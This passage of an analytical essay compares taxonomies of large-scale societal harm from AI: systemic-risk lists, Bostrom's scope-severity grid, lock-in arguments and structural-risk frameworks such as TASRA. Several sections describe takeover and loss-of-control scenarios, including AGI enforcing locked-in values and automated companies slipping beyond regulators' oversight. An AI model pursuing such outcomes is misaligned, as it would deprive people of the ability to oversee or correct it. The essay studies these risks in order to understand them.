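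Another difficulty is that Smuha's definition requires the setback to be wrongful. Cambridge Analytica arguably wronged somebody. But if human translators disappear because everyone reasonably prefers a free app, a country may lose an ability it will later need, and nobody seems to have done anything wrong. Either this is not a harm in Feinberg's sense, or the wrong lies with whoever could have prevented the loss and didn't. Much civilisational harm may be like this, so a taxonomy of it probably has to drop the word "wrongful" or broaden its meaning.

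### Thirteen systemic risks from 86 documents

Smuha offers three interests as examples, while Uuk and colleagues attempt a full list. They use the EU's term "systemic risk" for large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. In finance, the term usually means the danger that connected failures will bring down the entire financial system.

The research team searched three academic databases for English-language work that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "societal harm", "structural risk" or "existential risk". In May 2024 they had tested two search strategies on samples of results and chosen the one with about 25% relevant documents over the one with 13%. The full search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents, and a closer check reduced these to 86. The team then skimmed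 these, noting types of risk and, separately, anything that contributed to them.

This produced 13 types of systemic risk. Six are things that AI could damage: democracy, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, information (including how a society comes to know things), and non-humans, meaning animals and any AI capable of suffering. Four are harmful situations: large-scale discrimination, the concentration of power, threats to national and international security, and warfare with nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The next two, control and governance, concern people's hold over AI, which they could lose because systems act against human interests or because regulators cannot keep up. The last is "irreversible change".

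Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of risk, from the energy that AI training uses to terrorists' access to powerful systems. Several resemble Smuha's concerns, such as the difficulty of recognising harm and of deciding who is responsible for it. Keeping causes apart from harms is sensible, but the separation is incomplete because the speed of AI development appears both as a source of risk and in the description of the governance category.

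The "irreversible change" category has a bigger problem, because it combines a subject of harm (culture and social life) with a property of harm (permanence). It covers profound, long-term damage to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships that people may find difficult or impossible to undo. If a dictator used AI surveillance to abolish elections permanently, the loss would fit both this category and democracy. If AI companions made one generation lonelier but the next one recovered, the damage to relationships would be reversible, so it would fall outside this category, and no other category clearly covers it.

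A category for culture and relationships would be clearer, with reversibility recorded separately for all 13 types. Perset and Aranda similarly treat reversibility as a dimension of any harm. In fairness, Uuk and colleagues set out to describe how academics write about systemic risk, without judging whether any of the risks is plausible, so a category's presence in the taxonomy shows only that someone has written about it. Many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, and the team presents the list as a first version. The team also describes systemic risks as usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event, which fits the loss of democratic trust much better than it fits nuclear war.

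A classification need not have 13 categories. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) divides the systemic risks in the AI Act into four categories for a survey on how to reduce them: disruption of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, serious risks to public health and safety (including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones), and harmful bias and discrimination. Four categories are easier for survey participants to handle, but the loss of a culture or a skill does not clearly fit any of them.

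### Five areas of long-term impact

Another way to make a list is to ask where AI might have effects that people will still feel in a hundred years. This approach gives five areas, each of which AI could improve or damage.

- Scientific progress. AI that automates research could help to cure diseases. It could also help someone to make a dangerous pathogen before governments know how to respond.
- Cooperation and conflict. Better translation and better ways of checking promises could help countries to reach agreements, while automated military decisions could escalate a conflict that nobody wanted.
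- Power and inequality. A few companies or governments could come to control the most valuable systems, and surveillance could help them to stay in control.
- Epistemic processes, meaning the ways in which a society produces information, checks it and uses it to solve problems. AI could help people to reason, or it could divide them into groups with no trusted source in common.
- The values that steer the future. People could gain more say over where their civilisation goes. They could also lose it, either to AI systems with other goals or to competition that forces everyone to give up things they care about.

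Classifying harm by the institution damaged can give a different result from classifying it by the ability damaged. All of a country's newspapers could close while its citizens found other reliable ways to learn what their government was doing. A count of institutions would record a disaster, even though the loss of ability might be small. Conversely, a parliament can go on meeting and voting long after the real decisions have moved elsewhere. Abilities are probably the better guide to civilisational harm, but they are harder to observe than whether a newspaper still exists.

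Some areas, such as scientific progress, are closer to ways that harm can come about than to things AI could harm. Faster science isn't damage in itself, and if it led to an engineered plague, the harm would be to people's lives and health.

### The International AI Safety Report's two systemic risks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists only two systemic risks, impacts on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. The list is short because the report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and places some harms in other categories. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered, and it puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, so a reader in government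 could mistake the short list for a verdict on everything missing from it.

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly uses the term for the broader societal risks of deployment, beyond what individual models can do. The EU's definition instead depends on the capabilities of particular models. If one model could help a terrorist build a chemical weapon, that could be a systemic risk under the AI Act, but Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use.

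Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Nearly all their evidence about it concerns individuals. In one study, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In Smuha's terms, these are individual harms, or collective ones if they are widespread. A societal harm would be something like a country without enough doctors who could tell when the software was wrong. Bengio and colleagues mention that individual effects might accumulate until they cross a threshold and affect society more broadly, but they call this highly speculative and note that there is a lack of methods for measuring it.

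The evidence on jobs, which runs to late 2025, is better suited to assessing whole societies because governments already collect national employment statistics. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no relationship between AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Yet lost jobs are also a collective harm rather than a societal one, because they are the sum of many similar losses. They would lead to a societal harm if, for example, employers in a profession stopped hiring junior staff and this left the profession without senior staff twenty years later.

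### Where the lists agree and overlap

The table compares Smuha's examples with the three lists. A dash means the list has no category for that interest or ability.

| Shared interest or ability | Smuha | Uuk and colleagues | Five long-term areas | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government and law | Democracy; rule of law | Democracy; fundamental rights; governance | Power and inequality | – |
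| Equality, wealth and power | Equality | Discrimination; economy; power | Power and inequality | Labour market |
| Shared knowledge | – | Information | Epistemic processes | Human autonomy (in part) |
| Skill and judgement | – | – | – | Human autonomy |
| Culture and values | – | Irreversible change | Values | – |
| Human control over AI | – | Control | Values | – |
| Peace and security | – | Security; warfare | Cooperation and conflict | – |
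| Nature and non-humans | – | Environment; harms to non-humans | – | – |
| Science | – | – | Scientific progress | – |

Only equality, wealth and power appear in every column, though self-government and shared knowledge each appear in three. The lists are not independent, which weakens this agreement as evidence. Uuk and colleagues used Smuha's article to choose their search terms, and three of the eight people who wrote their taxonomy also worked on the 2026 Safety Report. The gaps may be more informative. Only Bengio and colleagues give human skill a clear place. Uuk and colleagues mention excessive trust in AI as a source of other risks but never treat the loss of skill as a harm of its own.

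Categories overlap within lists too. Suppose a government uses AI to flood the internet with false stories before an election, jails the journalists who expose it, and stays in power. In the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, this belongs under democracy, fundamental rights, information and power. Filing it under only one, as Slattery and colleagues would, hides the other three. Giving an entry several labels keeps them all visible, but the categories can then no longer be added up to measure total harm. Several labels would still usually be better, because the people responsible for elections, courts and the press all need to find the case.

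## Classifying harm by how many generations it reaches and whether it can be undone

Some philosophers classify a harm by how many people and generations it affects, how badly, and whether anyone can undo it. By these criteria, a country that loses free elections for six years suffers a different kind of harm from one that loses them for six centuries. Sorting harms by the institution they damage would put both losses under democracy, even though the grandchildren of people who lived through the shorter one might know about it only from school.

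### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope, its severity and its probability. Scope is the size of the population at risk, and it has five levels:

- Personal: one person.
- Local: a region or a distinct group.
- Global: all or a large part of the human population.
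- Trans-generational: humanity for numerous generations.
- Pan-generational: humanity over all, or almost all, future generations.

Severity has three levels. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. An endurable one does significant damage without completely ruining people's quality of life, and a crushing one causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Bostrom's grid has an example for each combination of scope and severity. The table gives these examples, with the three widest levels of scope in one column.

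| Severity | Personal | Local | Global, trans-generational or pan-generational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | Loss of one hair | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Global warming of 0.01 °C; loss of one species of beetle; destruction of one original Picasso |
| Endurable | Stolen car | Recession in one country | Thinning of the ozone layer; a dark age; destruction of cultural heritage |
| Crushing | Fatal car crash | Genocide | Ageing; "ephemeral global tyranny"; existential catastrophe |

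A catastrophe is existential only if it is both crushing and pan-generational. The examples closest to civilisational harm don't meet both conditions. A dark age and the destruction of cultural heritage are endurable, and an ephemeral global tyranny is crushing but doesn't affect later generations. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) likewise treats a stifling cultural or religious era as endurable, even if it covers the whole world, as long as it ends.

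A harm that never ended could be existential. Bostrom names four classes of existential risk, and only the first, early human extinction, requires everyone to die. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which is roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. In the third, flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but in a dismal way that nobody can put right. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them permanently.

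The philosopher Toby Ord uses a simpler list in his book *The Precipice* (2020): extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord would class a dictatorship that used AI surveillance to stay in power for ever as a dystopia, while Bostrom would class it as stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on how far its technology advanced. For AI, dystopia may be a more important category than collapse, since Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse with no recovery is extremely unlikely.

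### Harm that is local but permanent

Five levels of scope cannot describe every lasting loss. Torres (2015) criticised an earlier version of the grid in *A New Typology of Risks* for mixing space and time on one axis. The personal, local and global levels measure how many people a harm affects at one moment, while "trans-generational" measures how long it lasts. The earlier grid therefore had no cell for a harm that is small in space but long in time, such as a survivable genetic mutation that one family passes down indefinitely.

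The 2013 grid has the same gap, because Bostrom defines both of the longest levels as harm to humanity. This matters for cultural losses such as the end of Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars in 1209. It killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, as the philosopher William MacAskill recounts in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. On Bostrom's grid this is a local harm, in the same row as a recession in one country. Torres would rate spatial and temporal scope separately, and a taxonomy of civilisational harm should do the same, since many of the losses it is meant to record will be permanent but confined to one people or one country.

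Torres also objects that the earlier grid counted permanence twice, once in its widest level of scope and again in its definition of the worst severity as a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Bostrom's 2013 definition of "crushing" keeps that wording, which makes more sense if "permanent" means for the rest of a person's life. For example, a 60-year tyranny would be permanent in this sense for someone who is born and dies under it, even though it is brief for humanity.

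### Why permanence dominates the ranking

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might have a billion years ahead of it. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war.

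Bostrom calculates that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would then be worth a hundred million lives. He assumes that a life has the same value whenever someone lives it. Philosophers dispute whether people today can harm people who do not yet exist.

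Even for someone who accepts the assumption, the arithmetic is of little use for most civilisational harm. Two centuries without working courts would be a disaster for everyone who lived through them, but both that and a single bad decade are negligible next to 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Bostrom himself calls his advice to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb. Comparing recoverable harms requires a finer measure.

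### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, provide one. They consider an event and some feature of the world that it affects, such as the existence of a free press. Let T be how long the feature lasts if the event happens, ΔT the part of that time that is due to the event, and ΔV the total value that the event adds or removes. Then

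significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

and the product of the three is ΔV. Significance is how much better or worse the feature makes the world, on average, for each extra year that it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts altogether. Contingency runs from 0 to 1 in ordinary cases and measures how much of that time would not have occurred without the event. If one company's software destroys a craft for 500 years, but a rival's would have done the same 50 years later, only 50 of the 500 years are due to the first company and contingency is 0.1.

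In MacAskill and colleagues' example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have been present in the second and third periods anyway, and the event adds the first and fourth. The event therefore adds a value of 1 + 8 = 9 over two periods, so significance is the average, 4.5. Persistence is 4, the total number of periods, and contingency is ½, the share of those periods that the event adds. The product, 4.5 × 4 × ½, equals the added value of 9.

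The framework can rank a mild harm above a severe one. Suppose schools let AI do all the writing, and most adults lose the ability to set out an argument on paper. This does 2 units of harm a year for 500 years, but there is a 70% chance it would have happened anyway, so its contingency is 0.3. Suppose also that an AI-run disinformation campaign puts a corrupt government in office. This does 50 units of harm a year for only five years, and there is a 10% chance the government would have won without the campaign.

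| Invented case | Harm per year | Years | Contingency | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | 2 | 500 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Corrupt government | 50 | 5 | 0.9 | 225 |
| Lost skill, if people recover it sooner | 2 | 300 | 0.3 | 180 |

Losing the skill ranks as the worse harm, although perhaps nobody alive at the time would think so. The ranking reverses if the loss lasts 300 years instead of 500, and the break-even point is 375 years. It also reverses if the loss lasts the full 500 years but contingency is 0.2, which makes the total 200.

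MacAskill and colleagues warn that multiplying average severity by average duration can give the wrong total when both are uncertain. Suppose a harm is fully due to one event and is equally likely to do 1 unit a year for 10 years or 9 units a year for 990 years. Multiplying the average severity of 5 by the average duration of 500 years gives 2,500, but the two possible totals are 10 and 8,910, which average 4,460. The first figure is too low because the longer harm is also more severe. Political harm could plausibly follow this pattern, since a harsh regime may be better at staying in power. MacAskill and colleagues avoid the error by measuring severity as the expected change in value divided by the expected change in duration.

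The framework also omits the distinction between a long loss and an irreversible one, which Sienicki and Sienicki draw for collapses. A skill that people could relearn in a summer but never do gets the same total as one that nobody could recover. MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as an aid to estimating the value of events and do not claim it is definitive.

### Why AI might make regimes and values last longer

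So far, most attempts to lock in a particular future have failed. Hitler's planned "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list four reasons why states have been unstable: other countries interfere, leaders age and die, new technology favours new values, and people rebel. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove or weaken all four.

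They call a feature of the long-term future "locked in" at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one example. They are most concerned about global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others. Their argument that someone could bring this about has three steps.

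1. Preserve the values. Writing records only part of what people think, which is why nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a new technology. An AGI could store a detailed understanding of what its founders wanted and apply it to new cases. Copying protects the record. If each copy of a piece of data has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three independent copies fails only about three times in a million.
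2. Keep the institution loyal to them. AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise change sides. If the systems' values drifted as they learned, the institution could restart an original copy and ask it to judge hard cases, or consult many copies and take a vote.
3. Prevent disruption. An institution that already dominated the world militarily and economically could survive natural disasters by keeping copies of itself in many places. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

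Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, but they say little about how likely this is. They consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain.

MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely lasting effects. He imagines an AGI that enforces a constitution as its authors intended, as if the US Supreme Court could still ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. A regime might also design its citizens, most of whom could be digital, so that they never wanted to rebel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that AI could let countries make promises they could never break, such as to retaliate if someone attacks them with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating also hurts them.

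The technology would not have to be complete at the start. A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the time to act could come long before anyone can build a permanent regime. He estimates that the expected spread in how good or bad the long-term future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and much of it depends on AGI leading to explosive technological growth.

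### Lock-in without a dictator

A whole society might also become locked into a false belief without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which people learn from language models, the models learn from what people write, and both become more confident. In the paper's mathematical model, this feedback and too much trust in the language models together cause lock-in. In its simulations, the variety of opinions falls before beliefs become fixed, so a loss of variety might serve as an early warning.

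The same paper looks for that warning in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. It found drops in the variety of concepts that coincided with the release of new model versions, which its authors describe as partial support. The drops are evidence of a possible first stage, but people whose conversations have become more alike may still change their minds when given a good reason. The drops could also partly reflect a change in who uses the chatbot or what they use it for.

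*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a longer loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. Values in the model can settle on a consensus that is worse for most or even all groups, and this kind of lock-in may be harder to escape than one person's fixed habits. Well-connected people spread the problem further. When a developer sets values centrally, subcultures also become less distinct, even if people have little influence on one another. These results come from a model, and researchers would still have to show that real societies behave like it.

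*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen in government. Officials build the values of 2026 into systems that allocate resources, and the systems keep applying those values after people's moral views have changed. A welfare system built this way might still use the standards of its designers' generation to determine who counts as a family. Grey and Segerie likewise treat value lock-in as a risk that accumulates.

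These writers define "lock-in" differently. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) separates path dependence, in which earlier choices influence later ones, from lock-in, in which a choice becomes difficult to reverse. Ord's definition also depends on whether people can make a change. MacAskill points out that this leaves out an important case: a dictator could be able to restore elections but never do it, and his subjects would be no better off than if he were unable to. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem by defining lock-in in terms of probability, but they admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has deliberated for centuries and remains open to argument.

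A harm taxonomy should ideally record both whether anyone could undo a harm and whether the people able to do so have any reason to. Lasting change is not always harmful. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good to make basic human rights permanent, or to protect an institution from all changes except those made through a process its members endorse, such as voting.

### Doubts about lock-in

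The economist Robin Hanson doubts the case for value lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that immortality does not keep values the same. Firms, cities and nations can last more or less for ever, but their values often change, and software, which is also immortal, "consistently rots".

Supporters of the lock-in argument can reply that firms change partly because they have to replace their staff, whereas an AI institution could go back to an unaltered original. This is a good answer to the worry that values decay, but a weaker one to the worry that learning changes them. An AGI from 2040 ruling on a dispute in 2400 would first have to learn about 360 years of history, which might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues concede that humans seem to store their values mixed up with their habits and intuitions,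 and that if AGI does the same, it is hard to be confident that new experiences would never shift its values. As a last resort, they say, an institution could halt philosophy and even technological progress so that it never faced a case its original values couldn't handle. The main disagreement is probably over whether an AI system can keep learning without its values changing, and nobody can test that over centuries.

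The evidence on ageing is mixed as well. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that replacing dead leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Immortality alone would not produce a thousand-year regime if most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

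Hanson also doubts that any one group will gain enough power to impose its values on everyone. He thinks MacAskill relies on a scenario in which a single AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world. In a later essay, MacAskill replies that once AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead could become decisive, and that a single country could lock in its own values without ruling the world. MacAskill would like institutions strong enough to slow change and limit competition between values while humanity reflects, but Hanson thinks such institutions could themselves cause lock-in. MacAskill recognises this tension and calls it the "lock-in paradox".

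Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names this kind of lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Can anyone forecast persistence over centuries?

In the invented case above, the ranking of the two harms depends on a forecast that nobody knows how to make. Suppose people have a small, constant chance each year of recovering the lost skill. If that chance is one in 500, the loss lasts 500 years on average and is worse than the corrupt government, but if it is one in 300, the loss lasts 300 years on average and is less bad. No study of a society could tell those two rates apart in advance.

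A more general objection is that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out" over time, except perhaps for extinction. MacAskill answers that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot. He also notes that people who exempt an AI takeover from this objection are already forecasting the distant future, because AI systems would probably build their own civilisation, and calling the takeover a loss means judging that civilisation worse than a human one.

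Finnveden and colleagues also argue from probability that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At a chance of one in 1,000 a year, the probability is about 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. The argument assumes that such states exist and that the yearly chance does not fall. It does not predict when a society will enter such a state or which values will be involved, and classifying the outcome as a harm would require knowing at least the values.

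The best defence of using persistence is that, as MacAskill and colleagues say, even rough estimates can be informative when events differ in value by many orders of magnitude. Even with enormous errors, we can distinguish a harm that lasts five years from one that lasts half a million, but we can't distinguish a total of 300 from one of 225. This supports sorting harms into broad bands, such as within a generation, over several generations and with no foreseeable end, but not ranking them individually.

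### What is "similarly bad" to extinction?

People who warn about AI often mention extinction alongside other outcomes they consider about as bad. In a September 2026 blog post, Sebastian Benthall objects to Samuel Marks's phrase "the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". He wonders what could be about as bad as everyone dying, and he thinks people should be precise about a danger this large.

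Benthall breaks risk into a hazard, an exposure (the value of what is at stake) and the vulnerability of that exposure to the hazard. In one common story, AI helps someone design a virus that kills everybody. The direct hazard is the virus, so the world should worry at least as much about public health as about AI. In another story, AI systems dominate humanity without killing it, which is a different exposure. He thinks people who study societies and the history of domination should judge humanity's vulnerability to it, since humanity is "quite volatile, diverse, and resilient". Using one phrase for both stories leaves all three factors unclear.

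Bostrom and Ord tried to say which outcomes belong with extinction, so the category need not be empty. But their definitions rely on words such as "drastic" and "dismally", which people with different values will apply differently. Many Europeans in 1209, for example, would have called the end of Catharism a triumph. Benthall's objection therefore works better against the slogan than against classifying harm by reach and permanence, which can be done in plainer terms. "Three countries have lost competitive elections, nobody under 50 has voted in one, and only the present rulers could restore them" gives the exposure, the duration and the obstacle to recovery, so readers can decide for themselves how the harm compares with extinction.

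## Classifying harm by how it comes about

Some researchers classify harm by its cause, because prevention acts on causes. Three countries could stop holding competitive elections for different reasons. In one, a general might use AI to find and arrest the opposition. In another, faulty software might miscount so many votes that nobody trusts later results. In the third, parties might keep buying slightly more manipulative campaign software to outdo each other, until voters stop believing any of them. Limits on police databases might help prevent the first case, better testing the second, and campaign rules the third. To protect its own elections, a fourth country would need to know these causes, not just that the others lost theirs and for how long.

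### Misuse, accident and structural risk

People often divide AI risks into misuse, in which someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, in which an AI system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that this division draws attention only to the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the surroundings and incentives that shape people's decisions. For example, some argue that Europe's railways helped to cause the First World War, because their schedules were so interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate this, but if it is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as designed and without anyone misusing them.

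One kind of structural harm can arise when AI puts pressure on people who are neither malicious nor careless. For example, if AI helped one country find another's hidden missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. It might then escalate first in a crisis, which could lead to a war fought without AI.

Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous, even in cases that look like plain accidents. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigations of the 2018 Uber self-driving crash found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly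 thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A different engineer in the same job might well have made the same choice.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. This suggests why most long-range harm is structural. The police can arrest a criminal and engineers can repair a fault, but an incentive continues to influence whoever comes next. If a skill disappears over forty years, something must have discouraged people from learning it throughout that time, more likely a cheaper alternative than anyone's malice. Some long-range harm is misuse, however, such as when a ruler uses AI surveillance to keep his family in power for a century.

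The three categories overlap, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges. The Uber crash, for example, was both an accident and structural. Reserving "structural" for cases where structural causes are especially important would leave the category with vague boundaries. Negligence is also hard to place, since a negligent company doesn't intend the harm but is still to blame for it. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Rohin Shah says that "accident" can imply blame, as when people blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

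Competition can also make a technology safer. Car makers advertise safety because some buyers will pay for it. This incentive is much weaker when the damage falls on people who are not part of the sale, as civilisational harm often does.

### A decision tree based on responsibility

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies societal-scale risks from AI by accountability. To avoid gaps, it uses fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the outcome to avoid and divides it using questions whose answers cover every possibility. Critch and Russell point out that a classification can cover everything and still be useless, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They chose accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

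Their tree begins with a case in which AI has harmed a society, followed by five questions about the people who created the technology.

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for it? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". In one of the stories that illustrate the types, over half of people in their twenties come to rely on a free advice chatbot. It tells groups of friends to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and many leave their jobs or colleges together.
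3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected". An email assistant might learn that people use it more when it makes them nervous about offending each other, and gradually make a whole population distrustful.
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference, as when a company knows about the damage but carries on because the product makes money.
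5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Type 1 is the most relevant to civilisational harm. A real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage, but Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web" describes a case in which they might not be.

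The story begins with software that helps managers make better decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and competing versions spread through almost every industry. Companies that keep human staff cannot match the prices of those that don't, so they automate or close. At first, goods become cheaper, living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

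Then a group of automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another. They can supply all their own needs, so they no longer depend on human workers or customers. Their goals are a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing because there are no records people can read. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people rely on the companies for food and other basic needs, and farmland, drinking water and even oxygen are running short. In the best ending, humanity shuts the companies down and endures decades of hardship.

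No character in the story wants this result, and each company's decision to automate makes commercial sense. The most important point for prevention is that the companies stop needing people before anyone has agreed on when to slow down. Critch and Russell therefore want institutions that monitor how algorithms interact across the whole economy and whether humanity could still switch them off. They compare this to food regulation. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health even though nobody could notice the lead in a single meal, so regulators test the food. The comparison is apt, but food inspectors know how to test for lead, while nobody has an equivalent test for whether an economy is ceasing to depend on people.

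The other types depend on what the creators knew and wanted, which makes them awkward for recording harm. The email assistant would move from Type 3 to Type 4 once an employee proved to the directors that it was making users anxious, even though the harm to users would be the same. The focus on creators also makes some ordinary misuse hard to classify. If a terrorist used a company's general-purpose model to design a virus, the terrorist would intend to kill people but the company would not, so the tree seems to lead to Type 2, 3 or 4. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that TASRA also has no variable for whether humans were involved in causing a catastrophe, or how many.

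### Decisive and accumulative risk

Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers this only one of two possible routes. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event, which a healthier society might have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

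Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how small harms could have such a large effect. There are four stages:

1. A disturbance occurs somewhere, such as an error in one company's model.
2. It spreads through connections, for instance to other companies whose software relies on that model.
3. It grows, because each system builds on the last one's mistakes or because the effects feed back to where they started.
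4. The system reaches a threshold and changes suddenly, like a glass that withstands more and more pressure and then shatters.

The same can happen between the economy, politics and the military. Suppose a government uses AI to watch its citizens more closely. Citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 in which several such processes happen at once. Manipulative AI assistants have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments of all kinds practise mass surveillance, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and people's rights are eroding. A country might manage any one of these problems, but coping with all five leaves it little capacity to handle another.

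This hypothesis links the harms recorded in incident databases to the worst outcomes. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his own concerns about existential risk from Timnit Gebru's concerns about the ethics of AI, which he did not think were "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, enough of the harms Gebru worries about could produce an existential catastrophe. Somebody would still have to show that the harms add up, since societies also repair themselves. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that societies become more fragile overall. She does not try to set the threshold at which collapse becomes likely.

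Accumulative risk is also narrower than civilisational harm, because by definition it ends in unrecoverable collapse. It would leave out a society that lost most of its skilled trades but carried on in a poorer condition.

### How gradual disempowerment works

*Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slow route to existential catastrophe that does not require a collapse. In Sienicki and Sienicki's equation, the first term covers catastrophes without recovery, which include Kasirzadeh's route, and the second covers existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, which include Kulveit and colleagues' route.

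On this argument, large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song needs people who want to sing it. If AI can do more and more of what people do, these institutions may carry on without needing to keep people happy.

- In the economy, AI replaces human labour and then human decisions about what to make and where to invest. People lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.
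- In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read, watch and talk to. Ideas can then spread because they suit the machines that pass them on or exploit people's weaknesses.
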